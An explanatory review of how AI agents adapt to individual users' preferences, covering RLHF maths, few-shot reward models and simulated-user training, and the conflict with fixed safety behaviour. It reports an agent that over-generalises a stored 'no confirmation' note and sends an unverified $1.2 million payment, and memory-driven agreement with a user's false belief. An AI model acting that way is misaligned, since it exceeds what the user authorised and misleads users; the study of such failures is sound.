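# Adapting AI agents to new user preferences, and the conflict between personalisation and safety

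## What does it mean to adapt to a preference that was not in training?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money over many steps towards a goal that a person has set. Personalisation means changing an agent's behaviour to fit one user, such as how long its answers are, how bluntly it criticises and how often it stops to ask. Developers cannot train an agent on every preference of every user, so it has to infer what a user would want in a new case from a few examples, a stored description or a passing remark. Acting on these guesses can also change behaviour that the developer wanted to keep the same for everyone, such as honesty or care with other people's money.

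Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete some old files. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies that there is no need to check. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case of this kind, in which the agent saves a note not to ask for confirmation. In a later session, it sends a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody has verified.

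The scope of a preference is the set of situations in which the user would want it followed, and users hardly ever state it. The user's remark surely covered the rest of the old files. It probably also covers next week's clean-up, and perhaps the removal of an unused access token. It does not cover the payment run, but the wording doesn't rule that out, so the agent has to infer where the preference stops applying.

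### How assistants learn what people like

Most assistants learn about preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They use many of these records, called preference pairs, to train a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt with a single number, higher for responses that people would tend to pick. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well. RLHF is now one of several training stages, but it is still the one that handles style and tastes that are hard to quantify.

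The link between choices and scores is a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response leads by a wide margin and large when it trails.

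### One score for people who disagree

If a prompt has two acceptable answers, such as a brief reply (A) and a thorough one (B), and 60% of people prefer A, the best fit sets σ(r(A) − r(B)) to 0.6. The gap between the two scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This describes the crowd accurately, but the next step maximises the score. Because A scores higher no matter who is asking, everyone gets A, including the 40% who prefer B.

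More or better data would not help. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward model that perfectly represents human preferences split 51 to 49. A language model trained only to maximise that reward still gives the majority's answer every time.

In practice developers also add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model they started with. This softens the result less than one might hope. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that under this penalty the best policy gives an answer y with probability proportional to

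π_ref(y) · p^(1/β),

where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of that answer and p is the share of raters who prefer it. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to the 10th or even the 100th power. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that leans neither way, the 60/40 split turns into odds of 1.5^10, about 58 to 1, so A appears roughly 98% of the time. An 80/20 split, which is the paper's own example, ends at 99.9999%.

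The 60% figure could also describe two different populations. Everyone might be nearly indifferent and pick A six times in ten, or 60% of people might always want A and the other 40% always want B. The divided population needs two different assistants and the indifferent one does not, yet both produce the same anonymous preference pairs. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry fit treats all such variation as noise around one agreed ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, reports a proof that choices between two responses cannot reveal which types of rater made them. Identifying the types would require raters to rank three or more responses.

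When there are more than two options, the one that wins the most pairwise comparisons may be one that nobody much wanted. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Averaged over the readers, short and long summaries are each worth 1.33 points and medium ones are worth 1. But medium beats each of the others in about 50.3% of comparisons, because readers with a strong preference still choose it over the length they like least. Methods that learn from pairwise choices in effect count wins without measuring how much each reader cared, so they favour the medium summary.

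Siding with the majority is sometimes reasonable, though. In one widely used dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. Where disagreement is random, leaning towards the majority reduces the error, as taking a vote would. Shirali and colleagues also allow that one policy for everyone may be better where a shared idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. But a preference pair has the same form whether the raters differed in taste, made a slip, or were wrong about the facts.

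An obvious fix is to let the score depend on the person. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the reward as r(x, y, u), for a prompt x, a response y and a user u, and look for a separate best policy for each user, so people who want B can now have it. But while there was plenty of evidence about the crowd, there is very little about any one person, because most users have given too few judgements to learn much from. Few-shot adaptation tries to fit a system to a user from a handful of examples, often by also using data from people with similar tastes.

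### Four things called "unseen"

Papers on personalisation often report that a system can handle "unseen" users or preferences. "Unseen" can mean at least four different things, and a system that handles one may handle another very badly.

The simplest case is a **new user**, a person whose data were not in training but whose tastes may be quite ordinary. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kate, who asks an agent to bring her favourite drink. On the first day its memory holds nothing about her, so it asks, and she says Coke. With a new user, an agent has to infer preferences from little evidence or ask at the right time. The gap is easy to detect because the agent's record of the user is empty, which gives it a reason to ask.

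A **new kind of preference** is one that no user in the training data had or expressed. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines 20 preferences about how an agent should deal with its user, such as whether it may ask questions at all. It uses 12 for training and keeps 8 for testing. The agent has no data from similar users to rely on, so it has to work out how to act from a description of the preference. This is more like following an unfamiliar instruction than matching a user to known tastes. The difficulty depends on how much the new preferences differ from those in training. A model that has practised asking questions only at the start of a task needs to change little to ask them only at the end, so success there would reveal little about how it would handle a very different preference.

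Another case is a **new situation for a known preference**. On Kate's second day, the agent remembers that she likes Coke and serves it, but she is sleepy, and she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The agent identified the right person and knew a true fact about her, but still chose wrongly. The payment run at the beginning is the same kind of failure, with more money at stake.

In their work on the memory trap, Liang and colleagues distinguish two errors an agent can make with a stored preference. Let sc(H) be the set of situations in which the original conversation H justifies the preference, and sc(m) the set covered by the wording of the stored memory m. If sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), the agent made an error when it wrote the memory. If the agent applies the preference outside even sc(m), it made an error when it used the memory, and a word-for-word transcript of the first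 session would not have prevented that. For example, acting without asking might be right in one context, c₀, and harmful in every other. An agent that exactly follows the note "act directly, in c₀" does no harm. If the note is shortened to "act directly", the rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the probability that the next task is outside c₀. Liang and colleagues observed both errors in their experiments with current models.

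A preference's scope includes the people it applies to as well as the tasks. In one case from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with memory, a user likes to settle on the first workable option. This preference is worth remembering, but it is a poor guide to decisions the user shares with others.

The last gap is a **preference that has changed**, which researchers call preference drift. On the third day the agent brings Kate tea, following her earlier correction, but she now wants coffee. The stored evidence is recent and specific but out of date. As on the second day, the agent already has a stored preference, so nothing prompts it to ask, and it learns of the change only when she objects. It then has to update its memory, and simply deleting the old preference may be the wrong way to do that. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory in which each record contains a belief about the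 user, the circumstances it belongs to, and whether it is current or withdrawn. In one case study, the user had withdrawn a preference, and the answer options included three paraphrases of it. The agent could recognise and reject them because its memory still contained the old preference, marked as withdrawn.

### Where the adaptation happens

Information about a user can enter the system through the prompt, the agent's memory or the model's weights. The prompt is the text the model receives along with the request. A few examples or a short description there work immediately and need no training, but space is limited, and the description stays the same until somebody changes it. Memory is information that the agent stores and brings into later sessions, so the user doesn't have to repeat things. Somebody, usually the agent itself, must decide what to store and when it applies. The weights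 are the numbers that training adjusts. Changing them for one user can capture habits that the user never put into words, but it requires training and storing separate weights for each person, using very little data. Many systems combine these methods, for example by training one shared model to respond well to descriptions of users in its prompt.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, write an agent's policy as π(a | s, h, p_u), where the choice of action a depends on the state of the world s, the agent's internal state h, and p_u, its representation of user u's preferences. The action may be a sentence or a bank transfer, so preferences affect more than style. Users state some of their preferences explicitly, but such statements are scarce, so systems often infer the rest from behaviour. An agent may therefore act on a preference that the user never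 stated and might not recognise.

### What is supposed to stay the same

Safety behaviour is conduct that is meant to hold for all users, such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and checking before irreversible acts. Consistent behaviour means that two people who bring the same question in the same circumstances get the same facts, the same judgement of their work and the same decision on whether to help, even if the answers are worded differently. Researchers can test for consistency by comparing a model's answers with those of a stateless baseline, which is the same model without any information about the user. A model can be consistent without being safe, for example if it gives everybody the same dangerous answer. Some safety measures also require treating users differently, such as OpenAI's additional safeguards for users under 18.

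Developers already sort behaviour along these lines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, separates hard rules that no user can override from defaults that users can. Among the defaults, tone and style may change in response to hints, but truthfulness and objectivity may change only on an explicit instruction. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), personalisation in products such as ChatGPT should never override a principle above the "guideline" level, which covers tone and style. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets fixed prohibitions for a few high-stakes behaviours and relies on judgement elsewhere. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) had earlier proposed three tiers of restrictions.

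These distinctions exist in written rules, but personalisation methods do not guarantee them. A personal score r(x, y, u) is one number, so if a user rewards both warm answers and answers that agree with them, both raise the score in the same way. In a memory file, "prefers short answers" and "does not want to be asked for confirmation" are both lines of text that the model reads. The mechanism that lets a user change an assistant's tone can therefore also change its honesty, caution or refusals, unless training or an outside check keeps them separate. How often that happens is an empirical question. Doing without personalisation also has drawbacks, since it leaves the 40% with an answer they did not want and a programmer approving the deletion of every stale to-do file by hand.

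An agent should plainly vary some things between users, such as length, vocabulary and how much explanation a beginner gets. It should not vary whether it judges a proof correct or whom it credits with a quotation. One case in *MemSyco-Bench* tests whether an agent confirms that Einstein said something because it remembers that the user believes he did. Whether an agent should ask for confirmation before acting depends on both the user's preference and the action. Users are entitled to waive confirmation for their own scratch files, and OpenAI's guidance on side effects weighs avoiding irreversible actions against getting the job done quickly. But the same user, with the same stated preference, would want to hear from the agent before it paid $1.2 million into an unverified account.

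## How can a model learn a new person's preferences from a few examples?

A new user might compare two responses four or five times before losing patience. Reward models usually work from an embedding, a list of numbers, typically 4,096, that represents a prompt and a response together. Even the simplest reward model gives each number its own weight. Four comparisons leave almost all of these weights undetermined, and many different sets of weights would fit the four choices perfectly but predict different choices in the fifth comparison.

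Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *FSPO* that N comparisons can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, because each comparison has two possible outcomes. Four comparisons can distinguish at most 16 kinds, and eight can distinguish at most 256. To learn a new user's preferences from so few comparisons, a system has to learn beforehand, from other people's comparisons, how preferences tend to vary.

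### Giving a shared model information about the user

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps one reward model for everybody and gives it an extra input. A second network, the encoder Q, reads the user's past comparisons D_u and compresses them into a short list of numbers z_u. The reward model R then uses this code together with the embedding e(x, y) of the prompt and response:

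r_u(x, y) = R(e(x, y), z_u), where z_u = Q(D_u).

The encoder and the reward model train together, so the encoder gets better at extracting whatever helps to predict a user's choices. Training also adds noise to the codes. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this noise encourages the reward model to give meaningful scores across the whole range of codes, including those that no training user had. The networks need no further training for a new user, because the encoder can produce a code from that user's comparisons.

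SynthesizeMe (Ryan et al., 2025) uses a language model to reason about a user's earlier choices and write a persona that would explain them. A language model judge then uses the persona to choose between two new responses. The user could read and correct a written persona, unlike a list of numbers. However, the persona can go well beyond the evidence, because a few choices will fit many different descriptions of a person.

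In both methods the reward model's own weights stay fixed for a new user, so how well it adapts depends on the quality of the extra input. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that a few comparisons are often not enough to tell users apart, so the model has only a rough approximation of each. Findings differ on whether more examples help. Bose and colleagues found that VPL hardly improved as new users supplied more comparisons, while Cai and colleagues saw steady improvement in every method they tested this way, including VPL.

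### Giving each user a few weights

Another approach comes from recommender systems, which predict how someone will rate a film from the ratings of people with overlapping tastes. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, learns a small set of base reward functions φ_1 to φ_K that all users share. Each user u gets one weight per function, and the personal score is the weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_u,k φ_k(x, y).

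One base function might reward detail and another warmth, but the functions are learned in training and may not match any named trait. LoRe fits the base functions and the training users' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss. For a new user, it freezes the functions and fits only that person's K weights, so a few comparisons have to determine only a few numbers instead of thousands.

Fitting only the weights for a new user limits which preferences LoRe can represent. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so if every base function scores response A above response B, LoRe predicts that every user prefers A. No number of examples from someone who prefers B can change that prediction. LoRe can therefore fit new mixtures of the tastes it found in training, but it can't represent a taste that lies outside those mixtures.

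PAL, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, has a similar limit that is easier to picture. It places responses and users in the same space and assumes that people like the responses closest to them. A user's position, or ideal point, is a weighted average of K learned prototypes p_k:

a_u = Σ_k w_u,k p_k.

One version of PAL measures the squared distance ‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖² between a response y to prompt x and the user's ideal a_u, where f is a learned map that all users share. It predicts that the user will choose the response with the smaller distance. Another version lets the user's ideal change with the prompt. With three prototypes in a plane, the users PAL can represent fill the triangle between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to people outside this region unless it learns new prototypes.

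They also prove a bound on the error for new users in a simplified, linear version of PAL. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error is at most

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where D is the size of the embedding, N is the number of training users and m is the number of comparisons from the new user. The second term depends on K and not on D, which is why a few prototypes help so much. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The first term does not shrink at all with more examples from the new user, because it measures how well the shared part of the model covers people in general, and only more training users can reduce it.

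### Learning how to adapt

LoRe chooses base functions that fit the training users well, but these may not work best for a new user who has given only a few examples. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), by Cai and colleagues, keeps the same weighted sum but trains directly for quick adaptation. It is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model on many small learning problems so that it gets better at solving new ones. In MRM, each user is one problem.

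MRM divides every training user's comparisons into a support set, for adapting, and a query set, for testing the result. The inner loop starts from shared weights w_0 and adjusts them to fit the support set:

w_u = w_0 − α∇L(w_0; support set of u),

where L is the Bradley–Terry loss, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and α is the step size. The outer loop measures how well the adjusted weights predict the query set and changes the starting point, with its own step size η:

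w_0 ← w_0 − η∇ Σ_u L(w_u; query set of u).

The outer loop takes its gradient with respect to the starting point, w_0, so it has to account for how a different w_0 would have changed the result of the inner step. It improves the base functions in the same way. After this training, adapting to a new user requires only the inner loop.

A small example shows what the inner step does. Suppose there are two base functions, the starting weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the step size is 1. The user compares two responses. The first function scores the chosen response 0.8 higher than the rejected one, and the second scores it 0.8 lower, so the feature difference is d = (0.8, −0.8). Before adapting, the predicted difference in score is

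0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0,

which gives the user's choice a probability of σ(0) = 0.50. For this loss, a gradient step adds α(1 − P)d to the weights, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual choice. That is 1 × 0.5 × (0.8, −0.8) = (0.4, −0.4), so the weights become (0.9, 0.1). The predicted difference is now

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.64,

and the probability of the user's choice rises to σ(0.64), or about 0.65.

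The update also generalises to responses the user has never compared. For a pair with feature difference (−0.3, 0.5), the old weights give the first response a 52% chance of being preferred and the new ones give it 45%, so the model now predicts that the user will prefer the second. If the user had clicked the wrong response in the original comparison, the weights would have moved just as far in the other direction, to (0.1, 0.9), and the mistake would have affected predictions for other responses too. The experiments used a much smaller inner step size than this example, 0.001 or 0.005 depending on the dataset.

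MRM also gives more weight to users whose preferences it predicts badly, so that the most common tastes do not dominate training. The outer loop multiplies each user's query loss L_u by σ((L_u − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. With the published setting γ = 0.5, a loss one unit above the threshold is multiplied by 0.88, and a loss one unit below it by 0.12.

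### Adapting the language model itself

Singh and colleagues' few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) trains the language model itself to adapt, without a separate reward model. The prompt contains a few of the user's earlier comparisons, usually four or eight, followed by a new question. Training raises the probability of the response this user would choose and lowers that of the alternative.

For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, one version of the training objective defines

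h = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², with β again setting how far the model may move from its starting point. This pushes the model towards the chosen response by a fixed amount and no further. Because the earlier comparisons are in the prompt, and training covers many users with conflicting tastes, the model can only do well by using those comparisons. No weights change when a new user arrives. Reading the examples takes the place of MRM's inner loop.

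In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. Singh and colleagues train the model to write these descriptions by favouring ones close to the user's true description. They know the true description because their training users are synthetic, and each user's choices were generated from one.

Unlike these methods, which use whatever comparisons they are given, UserAlign, from *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, chooses which comparisons to ask for. It starts with a fixed pool of responses to the user's prompt and asks the user to compare pairs until it can identify the best response for them. It assumes the user's answers are consistent and error-free, so each answer can permanently rule out every set of preferences that contradicts it. This reduces the number of questions, but one mistaken answer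 could rule out the right response. Asking more questions also won't help if nothing in the pool suits the user.

### Which training users are needed?

A system that learns from its training users how tastes vary depends on those users differing in the right ways. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to specify which differences matter, using the same weighted-sum model as LoRe and MRM. Kang's condition is that the users' weights must together cover every direction in the hidden features that could change which response is best.

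Suppose two features matter, detail and formality, and every training user cares about both equally. One has weights (1, 1) and another has (2, 2). The system could overstate a response's detail by 0.5 and understate its formality by 0.5, and the errors would cancel in every training user's score, so their choices could not reveal the mistake. But a new user with weights (1, 0), who wants detail and does not care about formality, would get a score that is wrong by 0.5. Adding even one training user who weights the two features differently would help more than adding any number who weight them equally.

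Kang expresses this with the matrix G, the average of w_u w_uᵀ over the users. If g is an error in the features, gᵀGg is the average squared effect of that error on users' scores. In the example, G is 2.5 times a matrix of ones, and gᵀGg is zero for g = (0.5, −0.5). When G has full rank, every nonzero error changes at least one user's scores. Full rank is the simplest way to satisfy the condition, but it isn't necessary, because errors that never change a best response do no harm.

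Kang proves that under this condition, a simple learner that keeps refitting its model and acting on the latest fit has bounded regret. Regret is the total value users lose because the system's top choice was not their best option, and it is bounded if it stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Without the condition, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper therefore calls user diversity both necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

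The claim that diversity is necessary seems weaker than it sounds. The theorems cover a fixed, finite set of users and assume that each user's best response beats the alternatives by a clear margin. An error that is invisible to all of these users does not change their scores, so it does not change their best responses either. Given the paper's other assumptions, the diversity condition therefore appears always to hold for the users the theorems cover. Kang's guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset also does not list diversity among its assumptions.

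Diversity matters much more for a new user, whose weights can expose an error that cancelled out for everyone before. But the theorems do not cover new users. Kang connects them to diversity only by analogy with transfer learning, where a system must train on varied tasks before it can handle another. The idea is still useful for judging datasets, because it suggests counting the ways people differ as well as the number of people. It gives no reason to expect quick results in practice, though. Regret did level off in Kang's simulation, but the simulation had ten users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user.

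### How well does it work on real people?

Most tests with real people use two datasets. PRISM records the choices of 1,500 people from 75 countries in conversations with 21 language models. Reddit TLDR contains Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and records which summary each annotator preferred. Cai and colleagues compared the main methods on both. They kept 1,287 people from PRISM and 40 annotators from Reddit, trained on half of them and treated the other half as new users. They adapted each method to a new user with some of that person's comparisons, 50 on Reddit and about three conversations' worth on PRISM, and tested it on the rest.

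The table gives accuracy for unseen users, averaged over 20 random splits. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the model scored the person's chosen response higher, so guessing would get 50%. The Reddit figures come from training with 100 comparisons per training user.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no user information | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 |
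| SynthesizeMe, prompted | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| MRM, same embeddings as the shared model | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 |

The gains from personalisation are small. An off-the-shelf reward model with no training on PRISM predicts 59.5% of preferences correctly. Training a single shared model on PRISM adds nearly five points, and MRM's best result, 65.2%, adds one more. Part of that last point comes from newer embeddings, and with matching embeddings the gain is 0.7 points. Several personalised methods do no better on PRISM than the shared model, which uses no information about the user, and PAL does clearly worse.

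LoRe beats the shared model on Reddit, where new users supply 50 comparisons each. This fits Cai and colleagues' view that scarce data are a large part of the problem. They also found that meta-learning matters. When they trained each user's weights independently, MRM's accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the shared model's.

Averages can hide people whom a system serves badly. Among unseen PRISM users, MRM's accuracy for the worst-served tenth is 37.9%, well below chance. Without the extra emphasis on difficult users it would be 37.2%, so the emphasis barely helps them. Luck could explain much of the low accuracy, so it may not mean that the model gets these people's tastes backwards. The worst tenth are by definition the people with the lowest test scores, and each had only a few conversations to test on. If everybody had ten test comparisons and the model's true accuracy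 were 65% for each person, the lowest tenth would still average about 37%. Testing the model on a second set of comparisons from the same people would show whether the problem is real.

### When new users score as well as old ones

Similar scores for people inside and outside the training data don't necessarily show that a model adapts well to new people. MRM scores 65.3% for people in its training data and 65.2% for people outside it. The shared model's scores are almost as close, at 64.3% and 64.2%, because it learns nothing about individuals that could fail to carry over to new people. A personalised model that has learned very little about individuals will show the same negligible gap, and Cai and colleagues interpret the results of most earlier methods in this way.

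Evidence of generalisation would be convincing if a method were nearly as accurate for unseen users as for seen users, and much more accurate than a shared model. Chen and colleagues got this result with PAL on an altered version of Reddit TLDR, in which a rule replaced the annotators' choices. Most users always prefer the longer summary, and the rest always prefer the shorter one. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL reached 91.6% accuracy for unseen users and 92.8% for seen users, while a standard shared model reached 55.4% for unseen users. An older personalised method, which treated all new users alike, reached 91.0% for seen users but only 55.3% for unseen users.

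Ten comparisons are enough when people differ in one obvious way, but PAL's accuracy for unseen users is 65.9% in the experiment that used annotators' real choices. The experiments differ in other respects, but the labels are probably the main reason for the lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that datasets of this kind may show little variety, because annotators follow strict instructions about what makes a response good. Annotators who follow the instructions faithfully reveal little about their own taste, so a personalised model has almost nothing to learn from their choices.

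LoRe's best results also come from artificial users. Bose and colleagues created them by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions, which is the structure LoRe assumes. With nine examples per new user, LoRe reached 93.3% on the most diverse group, against 86.4% for a shared model. This shows that LoRe can recover such a structure where it exists, but not whether real preferences have it.

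The results on PRISM don't settle that question because they disagree. Bose and colleagues report 71.0% for LoRe on unseen users and 61.0% for a shared model. When Cai and colleagues ran LoRe on almost the same set of people, it scored 63.1%, a point below their shared model. Singh and colleagues report 82.8% for FSPO and 61.7% for a model trained on the whole population. The shared models score within about three points of one another across the papers, while the personalised results range from 63% to 83%.

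The reason is unclear. It may be the way researchers divide up the conversations. If a person's examples and test pairs come from the same conversation, the response they chose can appear in both, and a model could recognise it without learning anything about the person's preferences. The comparison by Cai and colleagues is the best guide for now, because they ran most of the methods under the same conditions. However, they did not include FSPO, and the method that did best was their own. No one knows how high accuracy on PRISM could go either, since people might not repeat their own choices if asked again.

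### FSPO's test with real users

To get preference data, Singh and colleagues generated 1,500 synthetic users from combinations of age, gender and location, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for questions such users might ask. For each question, language models listed several viewpoints and wrote a response for each. If the question was how to learn to cook, for example, one response might recommend videos and another a class. A language model then chose between responses on behalf of each synthetic user.

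Short descriptions often left these choices open. When they did, the pipeline picked a response at random and added a sentence to the description to justify it, so that later choices would be consistent with that choice. This reduced the average uncertainty of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is roughly the change from a 65/35 split to a 97/3 split. The refined users were therefore far more predictable than before, and probably more predictable than real people.

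FSPO then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on these users. The tests used synthetic users and questions that were not in training. GPT-4o read each user's description and judged which of two responses suited them better. The trained model's responses beat the original model's 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when the trained model first wrote a description of the user. The original model won 90.9% of the time when given the user's true description, so the inferred descriptions were nearly as useful as the real ones. On a simpler task, writing reviews, FSPO won 80.4% of the time for the types of user in training and 73.6% for new combinations of familiar traits, such as wanting a review that was both short and negative.

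The team recruited 50 people for the human study through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, with equal numbers across genders and continents. Participants first chose between pairs of responses to give FSPO examples of their preferences. Then, for each of 11 new questions, they chose between a response from FSPO and one from a comparison model. The team varied the order of the responses so that it wouldn't reveal which model wrote which, and kept them similar in length and format. Participants preferred FSPO to the original model 68.2% of the time, and to a model trained to imitate the preferred responses in the synthetic data 72.3% of the time.

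This is better evidence than a prediction score in one respect, because people judged responses that the system had written for them. But neither comparison model isolates the effect of personalisation. In tests with synthetic users, a model given the same kind of preference training but no user information won 72.4% of comparisons with the original model. Such training improves responses for people in general, and FSPO benefits from it too. The human study did not include this unpersonalised model, so some of FSPO's 68.2% win rate may not come from personalisation.

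In tests with synthetic users, FSPO's win rate rose from 65.7% with one example to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. It needed more than four examples to beat a model that used none.

### Why are the results so different?

FSPO's 68% is a win rate against a generic answer, while MRM's 65% is its accuracy at predicting which of two existing responses a person will choose, so neither figure can be converted into the other. The two responses MRM is given may differ mainly in quality, or not in any way the person cares about. FSPO writes its own response and can tailor it to the user.

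The questions probably matter more. PRISM includes many conversations about values and controversial subjects, in which a factual error or an evasive answer could put off almost anyone. Singh and colleagues deliberately avoided such topics and asked for recommendations, such as what to do at the weekend, and they designed the responses to represent different viewpoints. Choosing a quiet dinner over a rooftop party reveals much more about a person than choosing a good answer over a poor one. Eight well-designed comparisons could therefore easily contain more information about someone's taste than a few ordinary conversations.

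FSPO's training data also had many more users with consistent and clearly different preferences, roughly in line with Kang's condition. The study used real participants but covered the same traits and the same kind of question as the training data, so it tested FSPO on new users with fairly familiar preferences.

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving FSPO another participant's examples and checking whether people still prefer its answers. If the win rate stayed near 68%, the model would be writing better responses for everyone. If it fell to 50% or below, the improvement would depend on having the person's own examples. The same swap on PRISM would show how much of MRM's 0.7-point gain depends on using the right person's examples.

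## Does training on simulated users prepare an agent for preferences it has not met?

FSPO's synthetic users only chose between finished answers. An agent that repairs software works through many steps and may need to ask the user a question along the way, so it has to practise with a user who can reply. People are too slow and expensive for thousands of practice sessions, so developers tend to use a user simulator, a language model that plays a user with set preferences.

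Sun and colleagues' 20 preferences, 12 for training and 8 held back, are part of UserVille, a training environment of this kind. Their training method, PPP, rewards productivity, proactivity and personalisation.

### How UserVille makes a user

Standard test tasks for coding agents contain everything the agent needs, so it has no reason to ask questions. UserVille uses a language model to rewrite each task, keeping the aim but removing specific details. The agent receives the vague version, and the user simulator answers its questions using the precise one.

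In the main training task, the agent names the functions that need editing to fix a bug in a program. Its F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when it misses a function or names a wrong one. Agents that could not ask questions scored 64.5 on precise tasks and 44.1 on vague ones. Letting the untrained model ask questions did not help, apparently because it asked poor ones.

In one published session, a bug produced a confusing error message in a time-series tool. The agent tried several times to reproduce the error, failed, and asked the user about it. The simulated user replied with the exact three-step sequence that triggers it, which few people who file a vague bug report could do.

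The simulator also sorts each question by how much effort the user needs to answer it. The user can answer a low-effort question from the precise task. A medium-effort question goes beyond the precise task, so the user thinks about it and says "I don't know". A high-effort question would require the user to do some work, such as reading the code.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion parameters, on simulated users played by GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each user has one preference. In training, some want short questions, some answer only multiple-choice questions, some answer only at the start and some want no questions at all. For 6 of the 20 preferences, simple rules check whether the agent complied, for example by counting its questions. A language model judges the rest.

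### What the reward pays for

The reward for a session is a sum:

R = R_prod + R_proact + R_pers.

R_prod is the task score on a scale from 0 to 1. R_proact adds 0.05 if every question was low-effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. R_pers adds 0.05 if the agent fully followed the user's preference and otherwise subtracts a penalty that depends on the preference. The penalty is 0.1 for a long question if the user wanted short ones, 0.5 for an open question if the user only answers multiple-choice ones, and 1 for any question if the user wanted none.

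Take a user who answers only multiple-choice questions. The agent asks one that the precise task answers, then asks an open question that it does not answer, and finally names the functions with a score of 0.8. It gets no bonuses, loses 0.1 for the medium-effort question and loses 0.5 for ignoring the preference:

R = 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2.

If it had stopped after the multiple-choice question and reached the same answer, it would have earned 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.9.

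PPP runs eight attempts at each task and makes the behaviour in the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Before comparing attempts, it limits each reward to between 0 and 1. A perfect answer with both bonuses would earn 1.1 but counts as 1, so the bonuses don't affect its reward. An agent that fails the task completely gets zero whether it annoyed the user once or five times.

If the user wants no questions, an agent that asks one can score at most 0.05, even with a perfect answer, so it will probably learn to guess instead. Guessing does little harm in UserVille, where the training tasks only let the agent read code or search for information. But the agent never practises on a case like the $1.2 million payment, where it ought to ask despite the preference.

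### What training changed

The table shows results for vague tasks, averaged over all 20 preferences. In a low-effort session, the agent required no more than low effort from the user. If the agent answers wrongly without asking any questions, that counts as high effort, because the user has to find and fix the mistake.

| Agent | Task score, software | Low-effort sessions, software (%) | Preference followed, software (%) | Preference followed, web research (%) |
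|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 71.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| Full PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 76.9 |
| PPP without the personalisation reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Training on task success alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 48.2 |

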